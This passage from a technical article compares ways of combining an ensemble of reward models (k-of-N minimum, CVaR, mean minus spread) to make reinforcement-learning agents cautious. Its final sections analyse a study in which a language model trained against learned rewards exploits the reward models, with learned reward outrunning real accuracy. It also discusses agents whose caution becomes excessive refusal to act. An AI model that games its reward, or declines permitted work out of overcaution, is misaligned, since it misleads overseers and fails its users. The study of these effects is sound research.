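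In the break-even example, each model rates the guess above help with probability 0.88, so the lowest of ten models does so with probability 0.88¹⁰, or about 27%. If many designers each trained ten models and took the minimum, most would get an agent that asks for help, but about one in four would get an agent that guesses. With five models, 52% would get an agent that guesses, so the result depends heavily on the random seeds. If the designers instead averaged the lowest five of ten models, roughly seven in eight would get an agent that guesses.

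A small ensemble also limits how cautious the agent can be. With five models, c cannot exceed 1.16 on average, which is less cautious than 1-of-10. If 10% of the belief consists of models that penalise some danger, an ensemble of five contains none of them 59% of the time. Including at least one with 95% probability takes 29 models, or 299 if such models make up only 1% of the belief.

Someone with ten models can still get a steadier moderate policy by drawing five of them at random in each round and using the lowest score. The average c is 1.16, the same as for a single set of five, but the weight spreads over six models. The lowest-scoring model of the ten gets 50% of the weight, the next 28% and the third 14%. This reduces the dependence on any single model, although it cannot add possibilities that all ten lack.

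### The cost of error and the value of a fallback

If the reward already reflects the harm a mistake does, the average-case policy takes that harm into account. A lower k is easier to justify when the agent can make a mistake whose harm the training rewards never reflected, or when overrating an action does more damage than underrating it.

Tasks in which a mistake ends the episode have the second property, because one overrated step can lose all later rewards. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) compares two ways of combining an ensemble's predictions for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. One uses the median when updating the planner and the maximum when evaluating planned trajectories, and the other uses the minimum and the median, respectively. The pessimistic combination did much better. Under the maximum, the planner chose trajectories that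 scored well under a single ensemble member and failed when reality differed slightly from the prediction. The comparison is good evidence against optimism, but it doesn't show how much pessimism the task required, because it didn't include a version that used the mean throughout.

Researchers who tune caution for each task sometimes choose very little of it. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) uses ten value networks and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from their mean. The coefficient is 0.5 for four groups of tasks and 0 for mazes that a simulated humanoid must cross. Even at 0.5, the deduction is at most half a standard deviation, which is milder than 5-of-10.

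A cautious policy also needs an action to fall back on. In the digit task, Mohammedalamen and colleagues used one with a constant reward, which all the networks learned to predict. The value of that action matters as much as k does. If help is worth 0.1 instead of 0.25, the 1-of-10 agent in the break-even example guesses, because it values guessing at 0.14. If help is worth 0.5, the agent asks for help whenever the spread exceeds 0.065.

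If the models also disagree about the fallback, lowering k reduces its score as well as the scores of the risky actions. Suppose the predictions for asking for help have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of zero. Under 1-of-20, asking for help scores 0.25 − 1.87 × 0.2, or −0.12, while the guess still scores 0.04. The agent therefore guesses, though it would have asked for help if the models had agreed about that option. Before lowering k, a designer should measure the spread of the fallback's predictions on unfamiliar inputs. If it is nearly as large as the spread for the risky actions, more training data on the fallback will help more than a lower k.

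### Losses on familiar inputs

The reward lost to caution is easiest to measure on familiar inputs, where the true rewards are available. In the earlier tables, with a separate policy for each digit image, going from 10-of-10 to 1-of-20 lowered the average reward on familiar digits from 0.994 to 0.976. A designer willing to lose at most 0.015 per image could use 1-of-10, which loses 0.010, but not 1-of-20.

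Whether a loss of 0.018 is worthwhile depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. The 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 89% of clothing images. If a guess on such an image is actually worth 0, and the average-case agent would always have guessed, asking gains an average of 0.25 × 0.89, or about 0.22, per clothing image. The gain then makes up for the loss if at least 7.5% of all images are unfamiliar. If a guess is instead worth −1, because it does harm that training never revealed, the gain is 1.11 per image and the required share falls to 1.6%.

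### How far to trust the belief

According to Hahami and colleagues, choosing a rule means assuming a shape for the belief and a budget for the adversary. They think the minimum suits a designer who expects the reward model to be arbitrarily wrong in some direction.

They also point out that standard preference training harms calibration. It treats a response that 51% of annotators prefer the same as one that 99% prefer, so the trained model doesn't capture how much annotators agreed. They suggest training on annotators' stated confidence, with a squared-error score that rewards accurate probabilities.

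A designer who has some true rewards can estimate the right c directly. For each action that the average-case policy chooses, subtract the true reward from the ensemble's mean prediction to get the overstatement, then fit the line

$$\text{overstatement} \approx a + c\,s$$

The slope c is the number of standard deviations to subtract. If the overstatement rises by about as much as s does, the slope is about 1, and 3-of-10 is the closest match, with c = 1.07. If the slope is near zero, the ensemble's disagreement doesn't predict its errors, and there is no reason to choose a low k. The intercept a is the part of the error that remains even when the models agree, and no choice of k removes it.

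The true rewards should come from inputs unfamiliar to the ensemble, because a slope measured on familiar inputs may be too low for unfamiliar ones. In the digit task, a designer could train the networks without pictures of the digit 7 and then test them on 7s. The correct rewards for those pictures are known, so the test would measure whether asking for help increases the true reward, not just whether the agent asks more often.

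### Choosing from a curve

Each value of k gives a policy with some average value and some value in the tail of the belief. Plotting one against the other shows what each extra bit of caution costs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the reward models on a common scale, and decide whether to rank them once per policy or once per input.
2. Set aside some of the models for evaluation.
3. With N fixed, compute a policy for several values of k, for example 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 with N = 20.
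4. Calculate each policy's mean value over the models set aside, and its mean over the tenth of them that rate it worst.
5. Plot the tail value against the average, discard any policy that another beats on both, and choose among the rest.

Setting models aside for evaluation matters because a policy will look better under the models it was optimised against. The digit experiments had 2,000 networks, and 100 rounds with N = 20 used all of them. Fifty rounds would have left half for evaluation and probably would have been enough, since the values levelled off early. With 100 models set aside, the standard error of the worst-tenth average is about 0.19 times the standard deviation of the values across models, if those values are normally distributed.

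Suppose a delivery robot has three routes and can also stay where it is. The values are normally distributed, and the tail value is CVaR at 0.1.

| Option | Mean | Spread | Tail value | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 10-of-10 |
| Middle route | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 5-of-10 |
| Slow route | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 1-of-10 and 1-of-20 |
| Staying put | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | none |

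Moving from the fast route to the middle one gives up 0.05 on average and gains 0.16 in the tail, or about 3.2 units for each unit lost. Moving from the middle route to the slow one gives up another 0.10 and gains less than 0.08. The curve bends at the middle route, so 5-of-10 is a natural choice unless the designer thinks a unit gained in the tail is worth more than 1.3 units lost on average. Staying put is worse than the slow route on both measures, which a designer might miss if they saw only that it looked safest.

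In Brown and colleagues' blend of the mean and CVaR, the weight on the mean sets this exchange rate directly, and any weight between 0.43 and 0.76 would select the middle route. They describe levels covering the worst tenth or less as typical for risk-sensitive uses, but a milder level sometimes does better. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) plots average and worst-case performance for a robot that inserts a peg into a hole, using CVaR levels of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and ten random seeds. The best level was 0.5, and the paper warns that too low a level makes the robot too conservative. The uncertainty was in the robot's environment, not its reward, so the result makes a worst-half policy worth trying but doesn't establish that it will do best over an ensemble of reward models.

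The tail in such a plot comes from the ensemble's predicted rewards, so the last check should use true outcomes. A small test may not distinguish the candidate settings. In Afrin and Shihab's test on maths problems, the rules that beat the mean did so by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to 4.2). If a test can't distinguish two settings, the designer may as well choose the one with the higher average.

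### When there is too much caution

A low k gives a single faulty reward model a lot of influence over the policy. Suppose nine of ten models rate the guess as in the break-even example, and the tenth wrongly predicts −1 for every unfamiliar guess. The lowest prediction is then almost always −1, so an agent using a fixed 1-of-10 rule asks for help whatever the other nine predict. The average of the lowest five falls from 0.38 to 0.08, so the worst-half agent asks for help too. The mean falls only to 0.44, so the average-case agent still guesses.

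The same fault does little harm in a large ensemble. If one of 2,000 networks has it, a draw of ten includes that network 0.5% of the time, and the 1-of-10 score falls by less than 0.01.

Always discarding the lowest prediction would remove a faulty model's low predictions, but it would also remove a correct low prediction from the only model that detected a danger. The objective would also no longer be coherent, because worse cases could get less weight than better ones. Inspecting the models first is safer. In an ensemble of ten working models, each should give the lowest value on roughly a tenth of inputs. If one model gives the lowest value on most inputs, it probably has a fault or a different zero point.

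Caution can also turn into a refusal to act. The 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 68% of single letters, which would overwhelm a human helper if letters were common. The reward for help stayed at 0.25 however often the agent asked, so the objective did not discourage frequent requests. If people have to answer the requests, the reward for help should account for the time they spend.

An agent that always declines also never learns whether its pessimism was right. An and colleagues note that agents that can keep collecting data often do the opposite of k-of-N and add the standard deviation to the mean, so that they try uncertain actions and learn from the results. A low k suits an agent whose training has finished. If the agent will get feedback after deployment and its mistakes do little harm, a higher k lets it learn faster.

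A different form of caution, keeping the model close to the original, may cause trouble later in training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on recorded preferences using DPO, with three values of β, where higher values keep the model closer to the original. They then trained each version further against the mean of three smaller reward models and measured its accuracy on school maths problems. They measured damage by adding up, over this second stage, how far growth in the learned reward exceeded growth in accuracy. The damage rose with β, from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

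Sahoo and colleagues explain this by arguing that conservative training narrows the range of responses, which makes the reward models disagree more about them, and that further training exploits the disagreement. Their measurements support only part of this explanation. Disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the entropy of the model's output, which measures its variety, was almost the same in all three versions (0.81 to 0.82), and the derivation in their appendix implies that entropy rises with β instead of falling. The more conservative versions also gave responses slightly closer to the reward models' training data, although Sahoo and colleagues blame responses far from that data in their introduction and conclusion.

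The damage figures are also fragile. The experiment covers only three settings and one family of models. The penalty for changing the model in the second stage also grew with β, so the comparison does not isolate the first stage. The measure divides reward and accuracy by their starting values, and for the lowest β the difference between them reached about −3 million. That could happen if the model got no problems right in its first batch and the calculation divided by almost zero. Any later correct answer would then make accuracy appear to grow enormously, and the low-β version would show little damage for that reason alone.

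The experiment is a reason to test each stage of training rather than assume that caution in one carries over to the next. It is not evidence against a low k, because DPO's β holds the model near its starting point whether or not the reward models disagree. The second stage used the ensemble's mean, the average case. If disagreement causes the damage, a lower k in that stage might reduce it, but Sahoo and colleagues did not try one.
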